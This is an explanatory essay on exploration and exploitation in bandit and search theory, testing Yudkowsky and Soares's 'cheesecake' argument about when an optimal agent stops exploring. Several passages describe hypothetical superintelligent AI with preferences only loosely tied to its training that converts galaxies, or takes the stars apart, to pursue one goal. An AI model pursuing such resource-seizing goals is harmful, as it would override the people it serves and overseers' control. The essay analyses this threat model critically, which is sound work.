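# Exploration and exploitation for agents with open-ended or ill-specified objectives

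## What does exploring mean when the best outcome cannot be worked out in advance?

The exploration–exploitation trade-off, studied in statistics, economics and machine learning, arises when an agent must repeatedly choose among options whose value it can learn only by trying them. Each choice brings an immediate reward and information that may improve later choices, but the option with the best immediate reward is often not the most informative. For example, a diner who always returns to the first decent restaurant they find may miss a better one, but trying a new place every time would mean eating many mediocre dinners.

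The standard mathematical model of this situation is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines must decide where to put the next coin. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that Thompson's interest in the problem in 1933 came from clinical trials, where a doctor has to pick a treatment for the next patient while the evidence is still coming in. Robbins gave the problem its usual form in 1952, with a fixed number of options (or arms), each giving a random reward from a distribution that the agent does not know.

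Whether an agent needs to explore depends on what it gets to see. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts a news site with an investor. The site learns whether a reader clicked on the headline it showed, but learns nothing about the headlines it could have shown instead. The investor sees the day's change in every stock, so she can learn about a stock without buying it.

### A bandit problem with two options

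Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a very simple example with two options. Option A always pays 1/2. Option B pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 3/4 and is the better choice. The agent doesn't know these payoffs or probabilities. It tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far.

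One time in four, B's first trial yields no reward. B's average is then zero and A's is 1/2, so the agent chooses A from then on and never gets the new evidence about B that could correct its mistake. A later losing streak can have the same effect. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the chance of getting stuck on A is one in three, if the agent breaks ties in B's favour.

Choosing B to learn about it would be exploration. Exploitation is choosing whichever option looks best given what the agent knows, and the agent in the example does only this after its first two rounds. An agent settles if, after some point, it always chooses the same option. The horizon, usually written T, is the number of choices the agent still has to make.

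Regret measures the reward an agent loses compared with choosing the best option from the start. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(aₜ) the average reward of the option chosen in round t, then

R(T) = T × μ* − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)).

The agent stuck on A loses 1/4 per round, so its regret is about 250 after 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to the horizon. With a good method, regret grows more slowly than the horizon, so the average loss per round falls towards zero.

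Some agents have no last round but care less about rewards that are further away. A discount factor γ, between zero and one, expresses this by multiplying a reward t rounds away by γ to the power t. An agent with γ closer to one is more patient. With γ = 0.99, the weights on all rounds from now on add up to 100, the same total as 100 undiscounted rounds.

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. An agent should explore when this gain exceeds the reward it expects to give up. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.6, and the agent thinks option B is equally likely to give a reward of 1 three times in four or only one time in four, and nothing otherwise. B's expected reward is then 0.5, so trying it once gives up 0.1. If the trial fails, the agent goes back to A and gains nothing. If it succeeds, the agent's estimate of B rises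 to 0.625, and switching to B gains 0.025 in each later round. The two results are equally likely, so the trial gains an average of 0.0125 per later round. If the agent must settle on one option after this trial, trying B is worthwhile when more than eight rounds remain afterwards. If there is no final round and the agent discounts later rewards, its discount factor γ must be above 8/9. A Bayes-optimal agent does this kind of calculation over every possible sequence of trials and follows the plan with the highest expected total reward.

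A cruder method is to fix a period of exploration in advance. In the algorithm that Slivkins calls Explore-first, the agent tries every option N times, then takes the one with the best average in all the remaining rounds. A larger N wastes more rounds on poor options, while a smaller N makes the agent more likely to settle on the wrong one. With two options and T rounds, the N that roughly balances these losses is about T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3). For a million rounds, that is about 24,000 trials of each option, or about 5 percent of all rounds. For a trillion rounds, it is about 300 million trials of each, or less than a tenth of one percent of all rounds. So when there are more rounds, the agent should explore for more of them in total but for a smaller share of the whole.

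Some methods improve on Explore-first, which keeps testing an option long after the evidence shows it is worse. An agent can instead alternate between two options and drop one as soon as the data clearly show it is worse. Its worst-case regret then grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, whereas the regret bound for Explore-first grows with the horizon to the power of two thirds. Both methods still explore and then settle on an option, and the argument about cheesecake has the same structure.

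### Why the optimum may be out of reach

An agent that could compute the best option beforehand would choose it. It may be unable to compute it for several quite different reasons.

Sometimes the best outcome cannot be worked out in advance because the relevant facts are unknown. Foster and Rakhlin return throughout their book to the example of a doctor choosing among a few treatments. The doctor knows well enough what a good result would be, but not how patients will respond to each treatment. Reasoning alone cannot reveal this, so the doctor has to treat patients and observe what happens, and each time sees only the effect of the treatment given.

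Sometimes the best outcome can't be worked out because there are too many options to examine. A program that plays the board game Go has the complete rules, which define winning and in principle determine the best move in every position. But it can't find that move by checking every way the game might continue. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe how MoGo, a Go program from 2006, simulated continuations and used a bandit algorithm to choose which branches to simulate more. Exploring this way takes computing time, but it is much less risky than exploring on patients because a bad move tried in simulation doesn't lose a game.

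Finally, the objective itself may be vague or unknown. Suppose a couple asks an architect for a house that "feels like home". The architect can show them a hundred drawings, but their reactions may shift as they look, they may disagree with each other, or they may like a drawing and dislike the finished house. The couple may have no settled standard, or they may have one that the architect can't observe directly. Standard bandit theory is of little help here, because it assumes that every trial returns a reward and that this reward is the agent's objective.

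Unknown facts, too many options and vague objectives often occur together, but they need different remedies. More trials help with unknown facts, while more computing power or a better search method helps when there are too many options. Neither remedy necessarily makes a vague objective clearer.

### The cheesecake argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue against building superintelligent AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, they dispute the hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine would come to share human feelings such as curiosity and the dislike of boredom. They think calculation can do what those feelings do in people, and they use a cheesecake as an example of what such a calculation might lead to.

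They begin with an example they call vastly oversimplified, a world of levers that pay out rewards, with too many levers to pull in the time available. The best strategy, they write, looks like pulling some levers first, forming a model of how much the rewards vary, and then pulling one lever until time runs out.

Some goals are precise, such as making as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Eating tasty cheesecake is a vaguer goal, and nobody can calculate the optimal cheesecake in advance. The agent can rule out some options by thinking, such as a sugar cube, but it has to make and taste the plausible candidates to find the best one.

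If this agent had a billion galaxies to work with, it might spend its first million years, and one whole galaxy, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating any. It would continue until both the gains it was making and the gains it could still expect had become infinitesimal. Then it would switch all at once, turning every remaining galaxy into the tastiest kind it had found and eating only that kind until the end of time.

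An agent that uses one galaxy in a billion for exploring gives up a billionth of its resources. If the value of the future is the number of cheesecakes multiplied by their tastiness, this is worthwhile if it makes the remaining cheesecakes more than about a billionth tastier. The actual loss is even smaller, because the agent also eats the cheesecakes it makes while exploring. As with the trial of option B, the agent can use what it learns in every later round, and here the number of later rounds is enormous. It should therefore search for far longer than any human gourmet would, and stop only when the improvement it expects from further tasting is too small to matter even across a billion galaxies.

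Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they do not expect real superintelligences to care single-mindedly about cheesecake, as the agent in their example does. They expect the preferences of real AI systems to be "wildly complex" and only loosely related to what their developers trained them for. They also allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about gathering information. They hold that the cheesecake-eater's behaviour is optimal provided that tastiness is hard to analyse but stable once learned, and that the agent's preferences do not already include a penalty for boredom.

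The claim is therefore conditional: it concerns what would be optimal for a certain kind of agent, and leaves open whether anyone will build one. The conditions also remove most of the vagueness from the objective. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce tasty cheesecake as a vague goal, but they then stipulate that tastiness is stable and that tasting reveals it. The agent then has a definite standard, and can find out how well a cheesecake meets it by tasting it. This leaves a bandit problem with a huge number of options, which is much easier than the architect's problem.

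### Earlier versions

Yudkowsky made the argument before the book appeared, in a 2009 essay in praise of boredom. He argued that humans value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, not as the most efficient way to explore. An agent without that value, such as the essay's paperclip maker, would search heavily at first and then less and less as the returns diminished, always using the best method it had found so far.

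In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagined a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so replays "a single highly optimized experience" until the end of time. Yudkowsky added that most possible agents that maximise expected utility would explore only so much and spend most of their time on the best alternative they had found. In a later interview, Yudkowsky described an AI that lacked only boredom. It would use some resources at the outset to find the most exciting moment ever and devote the rest to repeating it, taking the stars apart and building civilisations full of minds that all live through that moment again and again.

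The cheesecake passage differs from the earlier versions in two ways. The 2009 pieces and the interview were mainly about how much humans would lose if a future lacked one of their values, whereas the cheesecake passage also makes a direct claim about optimal strategy. In addition, the cheesecake-eater stops tasting altogether at a single moment, while the paperclip maker's search tapers off. Diminishing returns alone seem to support tapering off at least as well as a sudden stop, so the sudden stop needs further support.

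### What the argument takes for granted

Yudkowsky and Soares state some of their premises outright and leave others implicit. In ordinary words, the argument needs all of the following.

- Options keep their value. The trillionth slice of the winning cheesecake has to be as good as the first. If the agent tired of it, or if its tastes drifted over the ages, repeating one recipe would stop being the best plan.

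- Gains from search shrink. There has to come a time when the next improvement is not worth looking for. If much better cheesecakes kept turning up however long the agent searched, the moment for switching might never arrive.

- Total value is number times quality. Each cheesecake adds its own tastiness to the sum, whatever else the agent has eaten, and variety earns nothing extra. It also has to matter very little when the agent eats it. An agent that discounted the future by just a hundredth of one percent a year would multiply anything a million years away by about 10^−44, and would have almost no reason to spend those years on research for the sake of what came after.

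- Exploring is safe. A disappointing cheesecake costs its ingredients and nothing more. No candidate poisons the taster, alters its preferences or wrecks the galaxy it needs for later.

- The agent can read its own taste reliably. In the story it never tries the same cheesecake twice while exploring, so one tasting has to reveal a recipe's true quality. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, one unlucky trial was enough to put the agent off the better option for good. With an astronomical number of candidates and any noise in the tasting, the opposite error becomes likely as well: the recipe with the highest score may owe its place largely to a lucky reading, and the agent would then fill a billion galaxies with it.

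## With a fixed set of options, does an optimal agent stop exploring?

The simplest case for the cheesecake argument is a fixed list of options whose average rewards never change, although individual rewards vary randomly. If the agent discounts later rewards at a constant rate, the best strategy is known exactly. An agent that follows this strategy stops exploring, but it sometimes settles on the wrong option. An agent that aims for low regret over an unlimited number of rounds should never stop exploring completely.

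### The Gittins index

In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a way to score each option separately, so that the agent only has to compare scores. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. Suppose an agent can either try an uncertain option or take a sure payment of λ every round. It may try the option for as long as it likes before switching to the payment for good. The agent takes the payment at once if λ is high, and tries the option first if λ is low. The option's Gittins index is the value of λ at which the agent is indifferent between these choices.

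For example, suppose an option pays 1 in every round with probability q and otherwise always pays 0, and a single try reveals which. Taking the sure payment forever is worth λ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the agent tries the option first and it succeeds, the agent gets 1 forever. If the option fails, the agent has lost one round and then takes the payment. Indifference means that

λ/(1 − γ) = q/(1 − γ) + (1 − q) × γλ/(1 − γ),

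so λ = q/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

With q = 0.1 the option's average reward is only 0.1, but its index is 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and 0.92 at γ = 0.99. The more patient agent would pass up a certain 0.9 per round to try an option with a 90% chance of failure, because it loses only one round's reward if the option fails and gets the higher reward in every round if it succeeds. Untried options get this bonus because the agent can drop them after a bad result and keep them after a good one. The bonus shrinks as the agent learns about an option, and an option with a known reward has an index equal to that reward.

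The index can favour a long shot over an option that looks better one step ahead. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with a search problem in which an agent pays to open boxes and keeps one prize. The agent already has a prize of 10. For a fee of 1, it can open a box that holds 14 half the time, or one that holds 18 a fifth of the time. Both are otherwise empty. If it could open only one more box, the first would be better. But the second has the higher index, 13 against 12, since (18 − 13)/5 and (14 − 12)/2 both equal the fee. Opening the second box first, and the other only if it is empty, yields 11.4 on average after fees, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order.

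Scully and Terenin state the general theorem that a strategy is optimal if and only if it always chooses an option with the highest index. A proof Richard Weber published in 1992 shows why by treating each option as a machine whose owner charges a fee per play. The owner sets the fee as high as possible without driving away a player who is free to quit. This initial fee is the machine's initial Gittins index. If bad results would make the player leave, the owner lowers the fee just enough to keep them, but the owner never raises it after good results.

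No player can expect to profit from these machines, so a player's expected rewards can't exceed the fees they expect to pay. Each machine's fees fall in a sequence that doesn't depend on how the player uses the other machines, and because of discounting, the total is largest when the highest fees come first. A player who always chooses the machine with the highest index pays the fees in that order. They also break even on average, because they never leave a machine while they could expect to profit by continuing at its current fee. Their expected reward therefore equals the largest possible total of fees, and no other strategy can do better.

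The proof assumes that the options are independent, that they don't change while the agent is choosing others, that the horizon is infinite, and that the discount factor is constant. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a counterexample with only two rounds, using a version of the index adapted to a finite horizon. One option has an expected reward of 0 and the other is less uncertain. The index rule picks the less uncertain option if its expected reward is above about 0.08, but the optimal strategy picks it only above about 0.12. In the paper's simulations, the two strategies were almost indistinguishable for two options and short horizons, so an agent that follows the index rule where the theorem fails need not lose much reward.

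### How an optimal agent loses the better option

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) applies the index to a choice between one uncertain option and a sure payoff. The agent tries the uncertain option while its index is above the sure payoff and avoids it once the index falls below. The agent learns nothing about the option while avoiding it, so the index stays below the sure payoff and the agent never tries the option again.

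Suppose the sure option pays 0.6 in every round. The uncertain one pays 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and otherwise pays nothing. The agent initially considers good and bad equally likely. Each success quadruples the odds that the option is good, and each failure divides them by four. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the number of successes and failures. When failures outnumber successes by k, the odds are 1 to 4^k.

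We can find when the agent should give up by considering a limited plan, which is to keep trying the option until failures' lead over successes grows by one, then take the sure option forever. If this plan isn't worthwhile at the current odds, neither is any longer plan, because it would mean continuing at even worse odds. The agent should therefore quit at the first lead where the limited plan isn't worthwhile.

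Let g be the average value of γ to the power t if the option is good, where t is the number of rounds the plan lasts. (If it never ends, this counts as zero.) The first try fails with probability 0.2, which ends the plan. Otherwise failures have to gain two, which is the same as gaining one twice in a row. So

g = γ(0.2 + 0.8g²),

and for a bad option the corresponding quantity b satisfies b = γ(0.8 + 0.2b²). The smaller solution is the right one in each case. At γ = 0.9, g is about 0.213 and b about 0.850.

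If the option is good, the plan lasts (1 − g)/(1 − γ) discounted rounds, which is 7.87 at γ = 0.9. If the option is bad, the plan lasts only 1.50. A good option earns 0.2 more per round than the sure one, for a total gain of 1.57, while a bad option earns 0.4 less, for a total loss of 0.60. The plan is therefore worthwhile if the odds that the option is good are better than 1 to 2.6. The agent starts the plan because the initial odds are 1 to 1, and it quits once failures lead by one because the odds are then 1 to 4.

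A good option may still fall behind by bad luck. Suppose it succeeds with probability 0.8, and let x be the chance that its failures ever outnumber its successes by one. Either the first try fails, or it succeeds and failures then have to gain two, so x = 0.2 + 0.8x². The relevant solution is x = 1/4. To lead by three, failures have to gain one three times, so the chance that they ever do is (1/4)³, or 1/64.

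| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the limited plan if the option is good | 1.57 | 15.1 | 150 |
| Loss if it is bad | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Worst odds at which the plan is worthwhile | 1 to 2.6 | 1 to 23 | 1 to 225 |
| Lead of failures at which the agent quits | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Chance of abandoning a good option for good | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/256 |

At γ = 0.99 the agent keeps trying the option when the odds that it is good are 1 to 16, and stops when they are 1 to 64. The chance of abandoning a good option falls roughly in proportion to 1 − γ as the agent becomes more patient, but it never reaches zero. If the option is good, this chance lowers the agent's expected total at γ = 0.99 by only about 0.3, out of the 80 that always choosing it would earn. Avoiding more of these mistakes would require more tries of options that are probably bad, which would lose more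 reward than it gained.

### What has been proved about settling

Michael Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) models a shop whose seller doesn't know how customers respond to different prices and learns only about the price being charged. Even a seller who always follows the optimal policy may end up charging the wrong price forever.

Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, prove a more general result for finite or countably infinite sets of independent options, with constant discounting and an infinite horizon. Each option's rewards follow one of a finite number of distributions, or "types", and the agent doesn't know which. Any option that an optimal strategy selects at a given moment has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever. More precisely, that probability is positive under at least one of the option's possible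 types. Better types are more likely to remain optimal forever if higher rewards are always evidence of a better type, but not necessarily otherwise.

The theorem does not by itself show that the agent is certain to settle, because a positive chance of settling at every stage does not guarantee that it ever will. If an agent that had not yet settled had a chance of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of settling at successive stages, it would have an even chance of never settling. It would be certain to settle if the chance always stayed above some fixed positive minimum.

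With finitely many options, the agent is certain to settle on one eventually, though not necessarily the best one. The exception is when the remaining options are exactly equally good, in which case it loses nothing by switching between them. If the agent tries an option infinitely often, it learns the option's true average, and the option's index converges to that average. It can't do this with two options whose averages differ, because the worse one's index would eventually fall below the other's and stay there.

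*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extends the incomplete-learning result to a general model in which an agent's beliefs about an option change only when it chooses that option. Incomplete learning also occurs outside bandit problems. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) studies an agent that controls a random process without knowing how the process works. It shows that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not always to the truth. Complete learning is optimal only in some cases.

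An optimal agent can avoid settling on the wrong option when the options are related. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) considers options whose average rewards all depend, in known ways, on one unknown number. Trying any option gives evidence about that number and so about all the options. The optimal agent settles on the best option with probability one, and so does an agent that always chooses whatever looks best. But if one option's payoff doesn't depend on the unknown number, the agent learns nothing by choosing it. Mersereau and colleagues show that the agent may then stay with this option forever even though another is better.

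Cheesecakes are probably somewhere in between. An agent that tastes one lemon cheesecake learns something about other lemon cheesecakes, but perhaps very little about chocolate ones. Whether an unlucky early tasting can permanently rule out a good recipe depends on how much the agent can still learn about that recipe by tasting others.

### Why low regret requires endless exploration

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, judge a strategy by its regret, with no discounting. They require a strategy to do well whatever the options' true averages are: as the number of rounds n grows, its regret must grow more slowly than any power of n, even n^0.01. They prove that any such strategy must try each inferior option, on average, at least about

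(log n)/I

times when n is large. Here log is the natural logarithm, and I measures how quickly trials would distinguish the inferior option from one as good as the best. For options that pay 1 or 0, with probabilities p for the inferior option and p* for the best,

I = p log(p/p*) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p*)).

With p = 0.6 and p* = 0.8, I is about 0.105. The formula gives roughly 66 tries of the inferior option in a thousand rounds and 132 in a million. Each thousandfold increase in the number of rounds adds another 66. The agent never stops exploring, but the fraction of rounds it spends exploring shrinks toward zero.

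The agent has to keep trying the apparently inferior option because its results so far may be misleading. Suppose it has tried that option m times and seen an average of 0.6. If the option's true average were slightly above 0.8, the probability of results this bad would be roughly e^(−mI). The agent would then lose an amount proportional to n by neglecting the option, so the expected loss is roughly proportional to n × e^(−mI). To keep this loss from growing like a power of n, m has to grow at least as fast as (log n)/I.

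Lai and Robbins also give a strategy that achieves this minimum. For each option, it calculates an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest average that is plausible given the results so far. It mostly chooses the leading option, but checks the others in turn and tries one whenever its bound is at least as high as the leader's estimated average. An option's bound rises slowly while it goes untried, so the strategy eventually returns to every option.

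The discounted agent does badly by this standard. Farias and Gutin (2022) prove in *Optimistic Gittins Indices* that for any fixed discount factor, there are problems in which following the Gittins index makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the worked example, at γ = 0.99, the agent has a 1/64 chance of abandoning a good option and then losing 0.2 per round. Over a million rounds that is an average loss of about 3,100, but with discounting it is only about 0.3, because the agent gives almost no weight to rewards more than a few hundred rounds away.

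A second difference is that the discounted agent maximises its average result over the situations it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, so it can accept a bad result in an unlikely situation. Lai and Robbins require good performance in every situation, including the one where the early results were misleading.

Farias and Gutin reconcile the two approaches by making the agent more patient over time. They use an approximation to the Gittins index with a discount factor of 1 − 1/t in round t. This corresponds to a horizon of about t rounds, so the agent always plans as if it had about as many rounds left as it has already played. For options that pay 1 or 0, with standard prior beliefs, they prove that the agent's regret matches Lai and Robbins's minimum. The agent never stops exploring because its planning horizon keeps growing.

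Extreme patience can also lead to too much exploration. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, reports a 1981 result by Frank Kelly. Under a technical condition on the agent's prior beliefs, the Gittins rule becomes a rule of choosing whichever option has failed least often as γ approaches one. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, this rule keeps the two failure counts roughly equal, so the agent spends a fifth of its time on the worse option forever. It earns an average of 0.68 per round when it could earn 0.8. For any fixed γ below one, Kelly describes an agent that first follows this rule to gather information, then gradually departs from it, and finally chooses the same option every time.

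Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake-eater fits neither model exactly, because it has a vast but finite stock of galaxies and doesn't discount. If it knows its horizon, it has a reason to explore early, while it still has time to use what it learns. Berry, Chen and colleagues (1997) note in *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* that as the end approaches, options with high expected rewards become more attractive even if they offer little information.

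The 2019 survey also reports how long this agent should explore if it has only two options and must try them equally often before committing to one. If every success rate is equally likely in advance, the best total number of trials is about the square root of 2T, where T is the number of rounds. For a trillion rounds, that is about 1.4 million trials. The Explore-first method that Slivkins describes would use about 600 million, because it is designed for the worst case, in which the options are similar enough to be hard to tell apart but different enough that choosing the worse one loses a lot of reward. Such cases matter much less in an average over all possible success rates. Either way, the agent explores in only a tiny share of the rounds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

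### Options whose value drifts

The results so far assume that an option stays the same while the agent isn't using it. If options can change, evidence about them goes out of date, and an agent may have good reason to return to one it rejected.

Suppose a sure option pays 0.6 per round and a second option pays 1 when it is in good condition and 0 when it is in bad condition. If the condition never changed, the agent would abandon the second option forever after one failure. Now suppose that before each round the condition has a 1 percent chance of being redrawn, with good and bad equally likely. After a failure, the probability that the option is in good condition starts near zero and slowly rises towards one half.

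At γ = 0.99, the optimal agent takes the sure option for 25 rounds after each failure and then tries the other option again, no matter how many times it has failed. By then, the chance that the other option is in good condition is still only about 11 percent, so trying it has a much lower expected reward in that round than the sure option. Trying is still worthwhile because a good condition lasts for 200 rounds on average.

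Faster change can reduce exploration. If the condition were redrawn before every round, the result of one try wouldn't help the agent predict the next. The second option would always have an expected reward of 0.5, and the agent would never choose it. Exploration remains worthwhile when options change often enough to make old results unreliable but slowly enough for the agent to benefit from new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that tastiness is stable once learned.

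### Exploring without giving up the best known option

*Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) studies an agent that can draw its income from one project while investigating another.

Their model has two projects, each of which is either good and pays a steady income or bad and pays nothing. The agent chooses one project for income and separately divides its attention between the two. Attention to a project may produce conclusive news about whether it is good, but the agent learns nothing from the income until the end. At least a share α of the attention must go to the project supplying the income. The two choices are tied together when α = 1, as in an ordinary bandit problem, and separate when α = 0.

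Lizzeri and colleagues prove that for any α below 1, the agent ends up with the best project in the long run. An impatient agent may start with the project likely to produce useful news soonest, but the benefit of investigating it further eventually declines and the agent turns to the other. This can fail at α = 1. For instance, if only good news can arrive, the agent stays forever with the first project that turns out to be good, even if the other is better.

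Separate exploration also makes the agent less willing to accept a lower income in order to learn. If a safe project pays R_L and a risky one pays R_H when it is good, the agent chooses the risky project for income when its probability of being good is above

(r + λ(1 − α))R_L / ((r + λ)R_H − λαR_L).

Here r is the rate at which the agent discounts the future, and λ is now the rate at which the faster kind of news arrives. With R_L = 10, R_H = 15, r = 1 and λ = 5, the threshold is 0.25 at α = 1 and 0.67 at α = 0. An agent that can learn only through its choices stays with the risky project until its chance of success falls to 25 percent, then drops it and learns nothing more. An agent that can investigate separately returns to the safe project when that chance falls to 67 percent, but continues to investigate the risky one.

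The benefit is greatest for moderately patient agents, because very patient agents lose little by exploring in the ordinary way and very impatient ones care little about what they might learn. The result also depends on the agent living long enough to use the information. Lizzeri and colleagues point out that a succession of short-lived agents might all neglect a project that takes a long time to assess, because none of them would live to benefit. Annie Liang and Xiaosheng Mu call this a learning trap.

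Attention has no other use in this model, so the agent gives up nothing by continuing to investigate. The cheesecake-eater could also keep a small kitchen for testing new recipes while the rest of its galaxies produce the current favourite. But the kitchen would use ingredients that could have gone into that favourite, and the expected benefit of testing might eventually fall below the value of the cheesecake those ingredients would have made. It would then be optimal to close the kitchen, even if a better recipe remained untested.

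## How long should an agent search when there are endless options?

An agent with a fixed list of options can eventually try them all, but an agent that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake may have endless options, so it has to stop with most of them untried. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, it stops when it can expect only tiny improvements, after using one galaxy in a billion. Gains from search usually do shrink, but the share of its resources an agent should use before settling can be almost nothing or more than half, depending on how quickly options become rarer as they get better.

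### When one more try is worthwhile

In the late 1970s, the physicist Richard Feynman had lunch at a Thai restaurant with his friend Ralph Leighton, who couldn't decide between his favourite dish, the ginger chicken, and something new. Feynman worked out a rule for such choices but never published it. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) deciphered his handwritten notes in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, and proved that the rule is optimal.

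The rule applies to a diner who learns a dish's exact quality in one try, can always return to an earlier dish, and knows how quality varies across dishes in general. The diner wants the highest total quality over a fixed number of meals.

Such a diner should try all the new dishes before repeating any. Gottlieb, in *Feynman's restaurant problem*, compares sequences that have the same number of new dishes and the same number of repeats of the best dish so far. Trying the new dishes first doesn't change their quality, and it can only improve the repeats, because the diner then has more dishes to choose from. This argument supports the sudden stop in the cheesecake story, which diminishing returns alone could not do. If one taste reveals everything about a recipe, the agent has no reason to reduce its search gradually.

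To see when it should stop, suppose n periods remain, the best option so far has quality b, and new options have an average quality of μ. Settling now earns n × b. Trying one more option and then settling earns μ on average in this period, and the better of the two qualities in each of the n − 1 periods after it. If X is the unknown quality of the new option, the extra try is worthwhile when

(n − 1) × E[max(X − b, 0)] > b − μ.

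The left side is the expected improvement multiplied by the number of periods left to enjoy it. The right side is the quality the agent expects to give up today.

The rule accounts for only the next try, but planning further ahead wouldn't help. As the agent continues, b never falls and n never rises, so once the inequality fails it can't become true again. The last new try in any longer plan would therefore not be worthwhile, and the agent should drop it. The same reasoning then removes the try before it, and so on.

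### Three spreads of quality

Suppose first that quality is uniform between 0 and 1, as Feynman assumed. A new option beats b with probability 1 − b, and by (1 − b)/2 on average when it does, so the expected improvement is (1 − b)²/2. The two sides of the inequality are equal at the threshold b = √n/(√n + 1). With a million periods left, the threshold is 0.999. One option in 1,001 exceeds it, so the agent searches for about 1,000 periods on average, which is the square root of the horizon.

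Christian and colleagues also derive thresholds for spreads with no maximum. In their exponential case, the fraction of options better than x is e^(−x), and the expected improvement is e^(−b). In their power-law case, every option has a quality of at least 1, the fraction better than x is 1/x², and the expected improvement is 1/b. The table shows the thresholds and the resulting average search times. W(y) is the number w for which w × e^w = y.

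| | Uniform | Exponential | Power law, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with n periods left | √n/(√n + 1) | 1 + W((n − 1)/e) | √n + 1 |
| Threshold with a million periods left | 0.999 | 11.5 | 1,001 |
| Options that exceed it | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in a million |
| Average share of a million periods spent searching | 0.1% | 8% | 40% |
| Average share of a billion periods | 0.003% | 5% | 40% |

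In the power-law case, only about one option in a million is good enough to stop the search at the outset, and the horizon is a million tries. The agent usually stops sooner because the threshold falls as time runs out, until an option it has already found is good enough. Even so, in more than a third of runs it is still searching at the halfway point.

Doubling the length of a search roughly halves the distance between the best find and 1 when quality is uniformly distributed, adds about 0.7 to the best find when it is exponential, and multiplies the best find by about 1.4 when it follows the power law. The gain from each further try shrinks in all three cases, but under the power law it shrinks too slowly for the agent to settle early. Over long horizons, the share of time the agent spends searching falls as the power law's exponent rises, from about 54 percent at an exponent of 1.5 to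 28 percent at 3 and 9 percent at 10.

The same formulas apply to the cheesecake-eater if each cheesecake counts as one period. Suppose a billion galaxies hold enough matter for 10^50 one-kilogram cheesecakes. If tastiness is uniformly distributed, the agent should taste about 10^25 of them, which together weigh less than two Earths. If it is exponentially distributed, tasting should use about 0.9 percent of the matter, or nine million galaxies. If it follows the power law with exponent 2, tasting should use 400 million galaxies.

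Tastiness may well have a ceiling, since a taster can enjoy a cheesecake only so much. Suk and Kim (2025), in *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits*, describe distributions with a ceiling by a number β, where the fraction of options within a distance x of the best possible quality is roughly proportional to x^β. Uniformly distributed quality has β = 1. A higher β makes nearly perfect options rarer and lengthens the search. At β = 5, halving the distance from perfection makes options 32 times rarer, and an agent following the stopping rule uses roughly one galaxy in a billion for tasting. So Yudkowsky and Soares's figure is right for some plausible distributions of tastiness and wrong by a factor of millions for others.

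Christian and colleagues also tested how people search. They showed 2,520 Americans 84 sample restaurant ratings each, then had them choose restaurants in an imaginary city for 7, 14 or 28 nights. People lowered their standards linearly as the share of nights remaining fell, whereas the optimal threshold follows a curve. In the first few nights, they explored more than a linear rule predicts. They were also pickier when ratings followed an exponential or power-law distribution than a uniform one, as is optimal, and their scores came close to the optimum. A linear rule would do badly over much longer horizons. With a million periods and uniform quality, for example, the optimal threshold falls only from 0.9990 to 0.9986 by the halfway point.

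### Paying to search

Feynman's diner eats some worse meals while exploring, whereas a shopper looking for a coat spends time and bus fares on the search and buys only one coat at the end. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, review the standard model of the shopper's problem, in which the agent pays a fixed fee k for each try and has no deadline. The agent should accept any offer worth at least as much as the whole search was worth at the start, because rejecting an offer puts it back in that position.

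If the agent doesn't discount, this means accepting any quality above the point where the expected improvement from one more try equals the fee. For uniform quality, that point is 1 − √(2k). A fee of half a millionth gives 0.999, the same threshold as Feynman's with a million periods left. The thresholds match because the diner gives up about half a unit of quality to try a new dish, and the quality of the final choice counts nearly a million times.

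*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) extends the model to options that differ from each other. The agent pays to open boxes and keeps one prize, as in Scully and Terenin's search problem, but it may also have to wait to learn what a box holds.

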